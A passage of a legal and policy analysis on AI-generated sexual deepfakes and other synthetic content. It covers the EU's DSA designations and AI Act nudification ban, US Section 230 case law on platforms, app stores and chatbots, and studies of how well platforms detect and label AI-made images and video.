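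Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) make a more promising argument in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They suggest that the chat function could be a "related system" of the search engine, in which case OpenAI would have to assess it even if it isn't a search engine itself. They also point out that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. But this doesn't settle whether it covers the chat function, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

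Vergnolle relies on the same phrase, "related system", in the Grok case. A broad interpretation there would make it harder for OpenAI to exclude the chat function, although the cases differ because Grok posted its pictures directly on X and most ChatGPT conversations are private.

The way a company packages its chatbot also matters. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, "as Grok is". X's designation covers Grok on X. Grok's separate app and website are harder to cover, because they would have to count as systems related to X or attract enough users for their own designation.

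Timing will also be a problem for OpenAI. Slaughter and May point out that it must assess new features before launch if they could have a critical effect on risk, and that AI products change through frequent model updates. If OpenAI treats an update as routine, it makes no special assessment unless the Commission objects, and by then millions of people may be using the updated product.

### What the nudification ban covers

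Designating X and ChatGPT places no duties on a small company that sells nudify tools. AlgorithmWatch (2026), an advocacy group, supported adding a ban to the AI Act because the DSA mainly deals with how platforms spread sexual deepfakes. A fake nude that a boy makes at home and shows to his friends may never reach a platform.

The ban covers realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. The European Parliament and Council define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, and exposed buttocks and female breasts. The ban doesn't cover cartoons and partially nude pictures that don't show these parts. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

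An ordinary bikini picture is therefore probably outside it too, even if the woman never agreed to the picture and finds it humiliating. Many of the pictures in CCDH's estimate may have been of this kind. The DSA can reach further, because X must consider gender-based violence and well-being even when the pictures are legal.

For a general-purpose tool such as Grok, compliance with the ban depends mainly on whether the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Examples in the law's recitals include removing material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider that runs its tool through a website may also have to follow up on cases of misuse.

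Open-weight models are a harder case. The ban on tools that lack safeguards applies only if people can make the images "without requiring significant technical modification". Adapting a model to one woman's photographs takes minutes on a suitable graphics card, and it is unclear from the article whether that counts as significant modification. If it does, the ban may not apply to the original developer, even though thousands of hobbyists can adapt the model this way. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

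The ban doesn't appear to bind app stores. It prohibits placing a banned system on the market, putting it into service, or using it. Under the AI Act, placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, which the company that made it normally does. The Act has a separate term, "making available", for supply by distributors further along the chain, and the ban doesn't use it. The recitals on the ban discuss providers and deployers but don't mention app stores. A regulator might argue that an EU-based store importing a foreign app is the first to supply it, but the recitals offer little support for this.

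Apple and Google still have to deal with nudify apps under the DSA because both run designated app stores, and so must assess and reduce the risk that their stores spread illegal products. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta for information.

The ban also strengthens complaints about individual apps. The DSA treats an offer of an illegal product as illegal content, so a listing for a banned nudify app can now qualify. Once someone clearly reports such a listing to Apple, Apple has to act promptly or risk losing the hosting exemption for that listing. The same rule applies to app stores with fewer than 45 million users, but they don't have to look for the risk before someone complains.

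## The United States: immunity for distributors and its limits

American law gives platforms more protection than the EU's hosting exemption does. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, the woman in a fake nude usually can't sue a platform for carrying it, even if she complained and the platform ignored her. (The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule still applies.)

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

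Its defenders begin by arguing that, in fairness, the person who wrote a libel should answer for it. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a neo-Nazi group that posts threats on its website. The group could end up in court, but the company hosting the website wouldn't.

They also argue that liability would make platforms delete lawful posts. Suppose a dentist threatens to sue a review site over a patient's complaint about a botched filling. The site earns perhaps a cent from the review, a lawyer would cost thousands of dollars, and nobody at the site knows whether the complaint is true. The site will probably delete the review, even if it is accurate. A politician could likewise threaten to sue over real footage of himself by claiming that AI had made it. With immunity, the site can leave the review up, and the dentist can still sue the patient.

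### The cases behind the law

Before 1996, courts applied the existing rules for publishers and newsstands to online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York decided that CompuServe was more like a newsstand. CompuServe carried a newsletter that another company wrote, and it didn't review the text before publication. A rival business sued over statements in the newsletter and lost, because CompuServe neither knew nor had reason to know about them.

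Prodigy, a competing service, did moderate its message boards, using content rules and software that screened for offensive words. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court ruled that moderating had made Prodigy a publisher, so it could be liable for a libel it knew nothing about. (The brokerage's founder later pleaded guilty to fraud.)

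After these two rulings, a service was safer if it never looked at what its users posted. Congress wanted to remove that incentive and to help online services grow with little regulation, as the Ninth Circuit recounts in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

Section 230 mentions publishers but not distributors, so it was unclear whether a service could still be liable for a post it knew about. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) settled the question for most courts. An anonymous user of America Online (AOL) had advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but he received death threats. He complained to AOL, and more of the advertisements appeared. A federal appeals court ruled against him, reasoning that a distributor is one kind of publisher and that if a complaint were enough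 to create liability, services would delete whatever people complained about.

*Zeran* is the hardest part of the immunity to defend. AOL knew about the advertisements, and under the older rule such knowledge made a newsstand liable. The court's prediction about deletion is plausible for the dentist's review, but it is much less troubling for a fake nude, because little of value is lost if a platform removes one by mistake.

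### The three-part test

Courts commonly use a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Section 230 blocks a claim if the answer to all three questions is yes:

1. Does the defendant provide or use an online service?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker?
3. Did somebody else provide the information?

Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake Yahoo profiles with nude pictures of her. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked her claim that Yahoo had carelessly failed to remove them, since a publisher's job includes deciding what to remove. But it let her sue over a Yahoo employee's promise to take the profiles down, because anyone can have a duty to keep a promise, whether or not they publish anything.

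The third question can be difficult because the law counts anyone responsible for information "in whole or in part" as a provider of it. The leading case concerned Roommates.com, a site that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter listings. Fair-housing groups called this illegal discrimination. In 2008, the Ninth Circuit held that a site loses its immunity if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. Roommates.com had done this by writing the questions and building the filter around them. It kept its immunity for what users wrote in a blank comment box.

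A company that loses its immunity can still win the case. Roommates.com won in 2012, when the same court decided that federal housing law didn't cover the choice of a roommate.

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and it allows some sex-trafficking claims. Congress can also add new federal duties. States have less freedom because Section 230 overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

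### Recommender systems

Recommender systems are difficult to classify under Section 230 because the platform chooses what to show but other people make the content. The Supreme Court considered this problem in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), in which the family of a woman killed in a terrorist attack argued that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. The Court didn't decide whether Section 230 applied, because the family's claim seemed likely to fail under terrorism law anyway.

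Lower courts disagree. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees, who argued that Facebook's algorithm had promoted posts inciting violence against them in Myanmar. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Judge Nelson (2026) illustrated their theory with two posts by the same user, a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The conspiracy post attracts more angry comments, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user learns to write more conspiracy posts and fewer recipes.

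The court still found Meta immune. It considered matching users with content part of publishing, and the refugees hadn't plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other popular posts.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, had reached the opposite result in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. As the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) explains, the court held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendations. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the same year that treated a platform's choices about its feed as the platform's own expression. The court reasoned that the recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 covers only content provided by someone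 else.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, rejects this reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. He argues that choosing which items to promote is a central part of publishing and doesn't make the publisher their author. This is a strong reading of a law about publishers. A newspaper also makes its own choice when it prints a libellous letter on its front page, and an online service could have been liable for doing the same until Section 230 removed that liability in 1996.

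Even so, all three judges in the Rohingya case wrote that their court's precedents had extended the immunity too far. The refugees asked a larger panel to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). For now, a platform that recommends an AI-made video of a dangerous stunt has a much better defence in California than in Pennsylvania.

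### App stores

An app store displays listings, takes payments and works with app makers, and several courts have treated these activities separately.

The main litigation concerns "social casino" apps, which sell virtual chips for games such as slot machines. Players who lost money are suing Apple, Google and Meta, arguing that the apps break state gambling laws. The stores process the chip purchases and keep 30%. EPIC's *In re: Casino-Style Games Litigation* sets out the companies' defence: other companies made the games, and the payment tools are neutral because every kind of app can use them. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, supports the players.)

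In September 2025, a federal trial court in California rejected that defence. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, Goldman quotes the court's reasoning that a duty not to process illegal payments would apply equally to PayPal, which isn't a publisher. The stores could also comply without looking at any app, by letting app makers use outside payment companies. Goldman objects that this amounts to avoiding liability by leaving the industry. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit for the second time.

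Courts have made a similar distinction with short-term rentals. Clark County, Nevada, required platforms to check listings and take down unlawful ones, and a court accepted Airbnb's Section 230 challenge. New Orleans instead barred Airbnb from collecting a fee for booking an unlicensed rental, and its rule survived. A state could try the New Orleans approach with nudify apps by forbidding app stores to take a commission on them. Stores would probably have to check apps to comply, but the law wouldn't order them to. The law wouldn't affect free apps or apps that take payment outside the store.

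A store can also lose its immunity by working too closely with an app maker. In August 2025, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, let the US government continue its lawsuit against EZ Lynk, whose service was a kind of app store for software that modifies cars. Some of that software disabled emission controls. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with the makers of this software before its launch and helped ensure that their products were compatible. The court reasoned that, if this was true, EZ Lynk had encouraged the illegal part of the software and was not a neutral intermediary.

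Goldman worries that every app store could fail this test, since they all set technical standards and review what they list. But publishing the same standards for everyone is different from seeking out the makers of illegal software. A store that coached a nudify app's maker through its review would be at greater risk of failing the test.

Distributors still face fairly little legal risk for ordinary listings. In September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit over cryptocurrency scam apps on Google Play, though the plaintiffs may revise it. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that the plaintiffs had accused Google of falsely advertising the store as safe.

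A distributor takes on more legal risk when it vouches for a particular product. In a 2025 case about an injury on a guided tour, a California court treated the travel site Viator's "Badge of Excellence" as Viator's own content. An app store that gave an AI app a safety badge might face the same argument. That risk could discourage stores from checking apps more carefully, even if lawmakers want them to.

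### When a platform's own AI writes the advertisement

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California ruled on two lawsuits about the same type of scam, in which fraudsters used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to promote Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares the rulings.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses scammers had used argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the scammers' advertisements. The judge dismissed the claims, finding that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had chosen the lies and Meta's targeting tools were neutral.

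In *Bouck v. Meta*, stock buyers alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped write the advertisements at issue, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The tool, Advantage+ Creative, rewrites text and alters images to make advertisements more effective. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a Reuters reporter's test of the tool. The reporter asked for an advertisement about earning 10% a week, and the tool added lines including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system". A scammer who enters one false promise may therefore get several more written by Meta's software.

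An earlier ruling from the same court, *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), had also let claims continue over what Meta's advertising tools contributed to scams. But in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate. These rulings are reasonably consistent, because software that removes a post adds nothing to its content.

The investors in *Bouck* lost anyway. In June, the judge accepted Meta's argument that if it had helped write the lies, the case was about securities fraud, and federal law bars securities fraud class actions brought under state law. Two similar lawsuits failed for the same reason in July.

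The March ruling could also discourage platforms from checking advertisements. Meta said it didn't know about the fraud because only software had reviewed the advertisements. The judge found this "confounding" and was willing to let a jury infer that Meta knew, since even a cursory look would have raised suspicion. Tushnet objects that this punishes Meta for using automated review rather than none. That would recreate the Prodigy problem for advertisements, though only where a platform loses the immunity because of its own tools.

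### Chatbots

A chatbot company has an even weaker claim to immunity because its software writes the whole answer. Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented characters, didn't raise Section 230 as a defence when Megan Garcia sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Pete Furlong, a policy researcher who worked on the case, called this "kind of a recognition" that the defence probably wouldn't work (Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*). This is only indirect evidence, since a company may leave out an argument for tactical reasons.

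Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden when both were in the House of Representatives, takes the same view. He said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Wyden has agreed that the law shouldn't protect AI output.

Some AI output is closer to other people's content. Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma told Nolan that immunity often survives when AI only pulls out quotes and snippets, as a search engine does. But suppose a map app's AI summarizes 40 customer reviews and wrongly says that a restaurant gave its customers food poisoning. None of the reviews contained that claim, so the restaurant would have a good argument that the app's maker created it.

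A company might instead argue that the chatbot is a separate speaker, since nobody at the company chose the words. Brown cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who answers that immunity for AI libel would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Jess Miers, another law professor, thinks developers are at least partly the creators of what their chatbots write. But she finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them, and she expects AI to need its own immunity.

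### Carrying and generating

These rulings tend to protect companies that carry AI output and expose those that generate it. For a fake nude made with a nudify app, the likely positions are:

| Company | What it did | Likely position under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Social platform | Carried a picture that a user uploaded | Immune, except perhaps for recommending it in the Third Circuit |
| App store | Listed the app and took a commission | Probably immune for the listing; unclear for the commission |
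| Model host | Stored weights that a user uploaded | Has a good argument for immunity unless it helped to develop them |
| App maker | Generated the picture | Probably not immune |
| Model developer | Trained the model and released it | Probably not immune for its own model, but the victim must still show that it is legally responsible for what others did with it |

American law therefore leans towards developer responsibility, especially for chatbots, where the developer usually runs the service too. This results from a sentence about message boards that Congress wrote in 1996, rather than from a deliberate choice about AI policy.

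Distributor immunity works badly when the company whose tool generated the harmful content is hard to find. A victim can sue OpenAI or Meta over what their tools produce, but she may be unable to reach the maker of an anonymous nudify app, and the distributors she can find are immune. Grok is a simpler case because X would have trouble treating Grok's pictures as somebody else's content, as it would under the EU's hosting exemption.

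### Lawsuits about design

In the most successful lawsuits against platforms since about 2025, plaintiffs have avoided the subject of content by arguing that features such as endless scrolling harm children whatever the posts contain. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a child's mental health.

On 10 April, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's similar case over Instagram proceed. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, Section 230 protects a platform from liability for other people's content, and Instagram's design features aren't other people's content. Meta argued that the features exist only to deliver posts, but the court looked at what had allegedly caused the harm. The state also accuses Meta of misleading the public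 about how well it kept younger children off Instagram.

Less than three weeks later, the Ninth Circuit rejected the Rohingya refugees' attempt to describe Facebook's algorithm as a badly designed product. One way to reconcile the two rulings is to ask whether the platform could fix the problem without looking at any posts. Instagram could turn off endless scrolling for 13-year-olds without knowing what they watch, but Facebook couldn't stop promoting incitement without identifying it.

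On that reading, design lawsuits will do little for the victim of a deepfake that a user uploads. They suit AI features better, because a platform would not have to review posts to stop its image tool from editing strangers' photographs.

On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid a trial. The case concerned thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction. The trial judge had dismissed some claims under Section 230 and let others continue, and Meta wanted to appeal at once. Under the ruling, Meta generally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether Section 230 blocks the lawsuits.

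Defenders of the statute consider this a serious loss. *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Mike Masnick, 2026) argues that the statute's main benefit is getting bad cases dismissed early. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Sophia Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Meta can afford long lawsuits, but smaller services can't and will take down users' speech to avoid them.

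The ruling's burden on defendants is real but easy to exaggerate. A trial judge can still dismiss a case at the start. The ruling matters when the judge wrongly refuses to, and even then the judge can permit an early appeal, as happened in the casino litigation.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that Meta was due to face four states and a $1.4 trillion demand on 18 August. Meta settled with the states that month, leaving the legal question to other cases.

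### Proposals to repeal or narrow the immunity

The broadest proposal is the Sunset Section 230 Act, which Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced in December 2025. It would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law, giving Congress and the technology companies a deadline to agree on a replacement. The narrower Algorithm Accountability Act, from Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly, would make large social platforms liable for injuries and deaths that their recommendation algorithms foreseeably cause.

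In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to remove Section 230 protection from generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because responsibility can depend on the user's request and the developer's safeguards, and because small companies might drop useful tools to avoid the legal risk. The bill would probably change little for chatbots if Cox is right that they have no immunity now. It could matter more for AI summaries and search results.

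Congress can also keep the immunity and add duties alongside it. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the House has passed a package of online safety bills for children, which several senators called "toothless", and that a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own in August on addictive design and AI chatbots. The two chambers disagree over whether platforms should have a "duty of care", according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

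The main argument against repeal is that platforms would again have to choose, as they did after the Prodigy ruling, between removing anything that might lead to a lawsuit and not moderating, so that they knew as little as possible. EPIC, which wants courts to read the immunity more narrowly, also warns that reading it too narrowly would push companies to censor too much, stop moderating or close. The two sides largely agree about the danger but disagree about how far the immunity can be narrowed before it arises.

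Even if Section 230 were repealed, the First Amendment would still limit lawsuits against platforms over speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts: Part Deux* describes a theory under which First Amendment protection grows as Section 230 protection shrinks, because the more a feed counts as the platform's own speech, the stronger its constitutional defence may be.

Congress could instead reverse *Zeran* for a few kinds of content, so that a platform became liable if it ignored a clear complaint. The EU's hosting exemption already works roughly this way for all illegal content, and European platforms still carry enormous amounts of user speech. Platforms probably fear lawsuits more in the United States because of class actions, which is a reason to keep the list short. Fake nudes would be a good candidate because the woman shown can say whether she agreed, and removing an image wrongly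 usually does little harm. A patient's negative review of a dentist would be a poor candidate, since the site can't tell who is lying and removing a truthful review could hide a real warning from other patients.

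## Can social platforms and recommenders detect AI content and limit its reach?

Under a rule that depends on complaints, a platform can wait to act until the victim finds the picture. China's labelling rules and the EU's risk duties go further by requiring the platform to detect AI content itself and then label it or limit its spread. The first factual disagreement between supporters of distributor duties and supporters of developer duties is whether platforms can do this.

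A platform can detect that AI made a file by reading metadata attached to the file, looking for an invisible watermark in the picture or sound, or running software that searches for traces of AI generation. Metadata and watermarks help only if the generating tool added them.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for this metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A tool that follows the standard attaches a digitally signed record of how it made the file. The record includes a code calculated from the file's contents, according to the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). If someone later changes the picture or the record, the code or the signature no longer matches, and checking software can report the mismatch.

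A valid signature doesn't prove that a picture is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA wasn't designed to determine authenticity, and that some parts of a file can change without making the check fail.

In practice, the bigger weakness is that anyone can remove the record. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on, as did cropping the video. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a missing record would be suspicious only if ordinary photographs carried one too.

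Platforms often remove the C2PA record themselves. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had the record, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

### Invisible watermarks

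A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the image itself. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system, in which one program adds a hidden pattern to a finished image and another detects it. OpenAI and the video company Runway now also use SynthID.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, found that these marks can survive an upload. The researchers posted AI-made files on the four platforms, then downloaded copies where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their own companies' signals.

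A skilled attacker can remove a watermark. Young and colleagues cite research that achieved nearly perfect removal with little damage to the image or sound. Attackers can also add a watermark to a genuine photograph to make it look fake. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may never add a watermark.

A platform also needs the right detection software. If an AI company makes its detector public, platforms and journalists can use it, but an attacker can keep editing a picture until the detector stops finding the mark. California and EU rules that began to apply in August 2026 call for public detectors. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 AI companies and found that seven didn't appear to have one. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognized all the test images from its own AI tool.

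### Software that looks for traces

If a file has no metadata or watermark, the platform has to rely on a classifier, which is software trained to tell AI content from real content. The classifier may check for odd textures, unnatural movement or impossible details. This works without the AI company's cooperation, but the classifier can only estimate how likely it is that AI made the file.

Young and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's detectors could be about 95% accurate on content from familiar AI models when nobody is trying to fool them. Detectors have done much worse in tests on more realistic material. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash did best overall, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6%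 of the photographs. The ten specialized visual detectors caught on average only 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs.

General-purpose models have an advantage because they can use information about events. Kimi K3 correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. This information is less useful for a fake about something that happened an hour ago. The test also contained only fakes that someone had already exposed, so detectors might do worse on more convincing ones.

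Video is harder still. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 clips put through a simulation of social platforms' compression. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. Compression was a large part of the problem. One detector had a 93% chance of rating a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video before compression, but after five rounds the chance was close to 50%, no better than guessing.

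People also did poorly. Volunteers who watched 22 of the clips were correct about 55% of the time, and AI specialists did no better than undergraduates. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found that videos that mislead people are also hard for detectors to classify.

These results may understate what platforms can do. Liu and colleagues didn't test the large general-purpose models that did best on images, and platforms may have better private detectors. But basing a law on that possibility would be unwise.

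### What platforms label in practice

In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator tested the whole labelling process by posting 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool.

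Google and Meta each controlled both the AI tool and the platform, so their failures are hard to blame on uncooperative AI companies. A law requiring platforms to read the marks already in AI content could fix many of these failures without any advance in detection.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, the March 2026 follow-up, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test in September with ten AI tools:

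| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March test | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' September test |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The tests used different files, so the table can't show exactly how much any platform improved. The platforms still missed easy cases in September. Fifteen of the 17 files had machine-readable AI signals, and TikTok and YouTube failed to label OpenAI's files, which had both C2PA records and watermarks.

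Some failures in March came from companies using different formats. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains that Meta's AI tool marked its images with an older type of metadata. Instagram seemed to read that type but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's version of the C2PA record.

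Rijsbosch and colleagues also looked at posts from ordinary users, using new accounts to search for terms such as "flood" and "war". Among 400 of the resulting posts, they identified 43 realistic fakes, of which the platforms had labelled 14 (33%). With so few posts, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half from sampling error alone. Realistic fakes across their wider sample, which included posts found with AI-related search terms, had a median of 160,000 views.

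The researchers counted a post as fake only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms occasionally did better. Five posts that the researchers couldn't confidently identify as AI-made already had an AI label.

Platforms are still changing their systems. YouTube introduced a new internal detector in May 2026, and in the researchers' YouTube sample, posts uploaded from July onwards were labelled much more often than earlier ones. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X was testing automatic tagging of AI posts in November.

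California will require some of what voluntary promises haven't achieved. From January 2027, large platforms must check uploads for metadata that follows a recognized standard, keep it where technically feasible, and tell users when it reliably indicates AI content. Young and colleagues warn that the law could also lead platforms to display unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. Someone could then change a genuine photograph's metadata so that platforms label it as AI.

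### Asking the person who posts

India's 2026 rules require platforms to collect and verify users' declarations about AI content. Under the government's 2025 draft, as Young and colleagues describe it, a large social platform would ask users whether AI had made or altered their upload, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if the declaration or the check confirmed that it had.

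In China, if a user declares that content is AI-made but it lacks the hidden mark, the label says only that the content might be AI-made. Under the Indian draft, the user's declaration was enough for a full label.

Declarations take little effort, and many honest users will make them. Creators had added 42% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. A fraudster will deny using AI, and the platform will need metadata, watermarks and classifiers to check that answer. Asking users still has some value because a platform can penalize a false answer without proving that the post did any harm.

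### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose, in an invented example, that users upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful fakes. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts would flag 900 fakes and 49,950 other posts.

| | Posts | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fakes | 1,000 | 900 |
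| Everything else | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,850 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flags, or 1.8%, are correct. If the platform deleted everything the detector flagged, it would remove about 55 innocent posts for each harmful fake. Innocent posts outnumber harmful fakes by 999 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Catching all 1,000 fakes would raise the share of correct flags only to about 2%. If the detector still caught 90% of the fakes but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of other posts, 47% of its flags would be correct. The best image detector in Yu and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 1.6% of photographs, which would mean about 16,000 wrong flags in this example.

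The platform could have people review the flags before it acts. At 30 seconds each, 50,850 reviews would take about 424 hours, and a reviewer might not recognize the fakes either. The platform could also use a milder remedy than deletion, such as a label. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its internal detector added, but not labels based on more reliable evidence.

### "AI-made" and "harmful" are different targets

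The detector in that example looked for harmful fakes, but real detectors usually look for AI content, whether or not it is harmful. Suppose 100,000 of the million posts are AI-made, including all 1,000 harmful fakes. A perfect AI detector would flag all 100,000, and only 1% of them would be harmful. Most of the others might be cartoons, birthday cards or advertisements.

A perfect AI detector would also miss harmful posts that don't involve AI. Yu and colleagues give the example of a genuine photograph shared with the wrong date. A real picture of an old flood, posted during a new one, can send people away from a safe road as effectively as a fake.

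AI may change only a tiny part of a photograph. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. Almost everything else in the picture was real. Someone who brightens a holiday photo with AI may change far more of the picture without misleading anyone.

Evidence that AI made a post is a reasonable basis for a legal duty to label it, but a duty to delete it also needs evidence of harm, such as a victim's complaint, a link to a fake bank, or a caption that presents an invented explosion as news.

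### Limiting reach without deleting anything

As an option between labelling a post and deleting it, a platform can leave it up but stop recommending it to people who don't follow the account.

Viewing and sharing figures can help platforms stop mass deception. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes a TikTok video of the White House in which a voice resembling Donald Trump's berates his Cabinet. The video had no AI label and got more than 3 million views in a few days. TikTok could see the view count rising, while the company whose tool made the voice had no way to know that the clip was spreading.

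Reviewing only the posts that become popular can also help with the problem of false flags. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 harmful fakes would get 1,000,000 views each and the other 990 would get 100 each, for a total of about 10.1 million views. If the platform stops every post at 10,000 views until a person has checked it, and the reviewers recognize all 10 popular fakes, total views fall to about 199,000, a drop of 98%. If only 5,000 of the million posts reach 10,000 views, the reviewers have a tenth as much work as they would if they checked every post the detector flags.

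The same rule leaves the other 990 fakes untouched. It would also delay real footage of a disaster when people most need it, and reviewers wouldn't recognize every fake.

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced a rule under which Facebook and Instagram limit the reach of realistic AI content that creators haven't disclosed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). A creator can make the post eligible for recommendations again by disclosing the use of AI or asking for a review. Meta will also stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. The rule gives creators a reason to disclose AI use, but Meta still has to detect the undisclosed content first.

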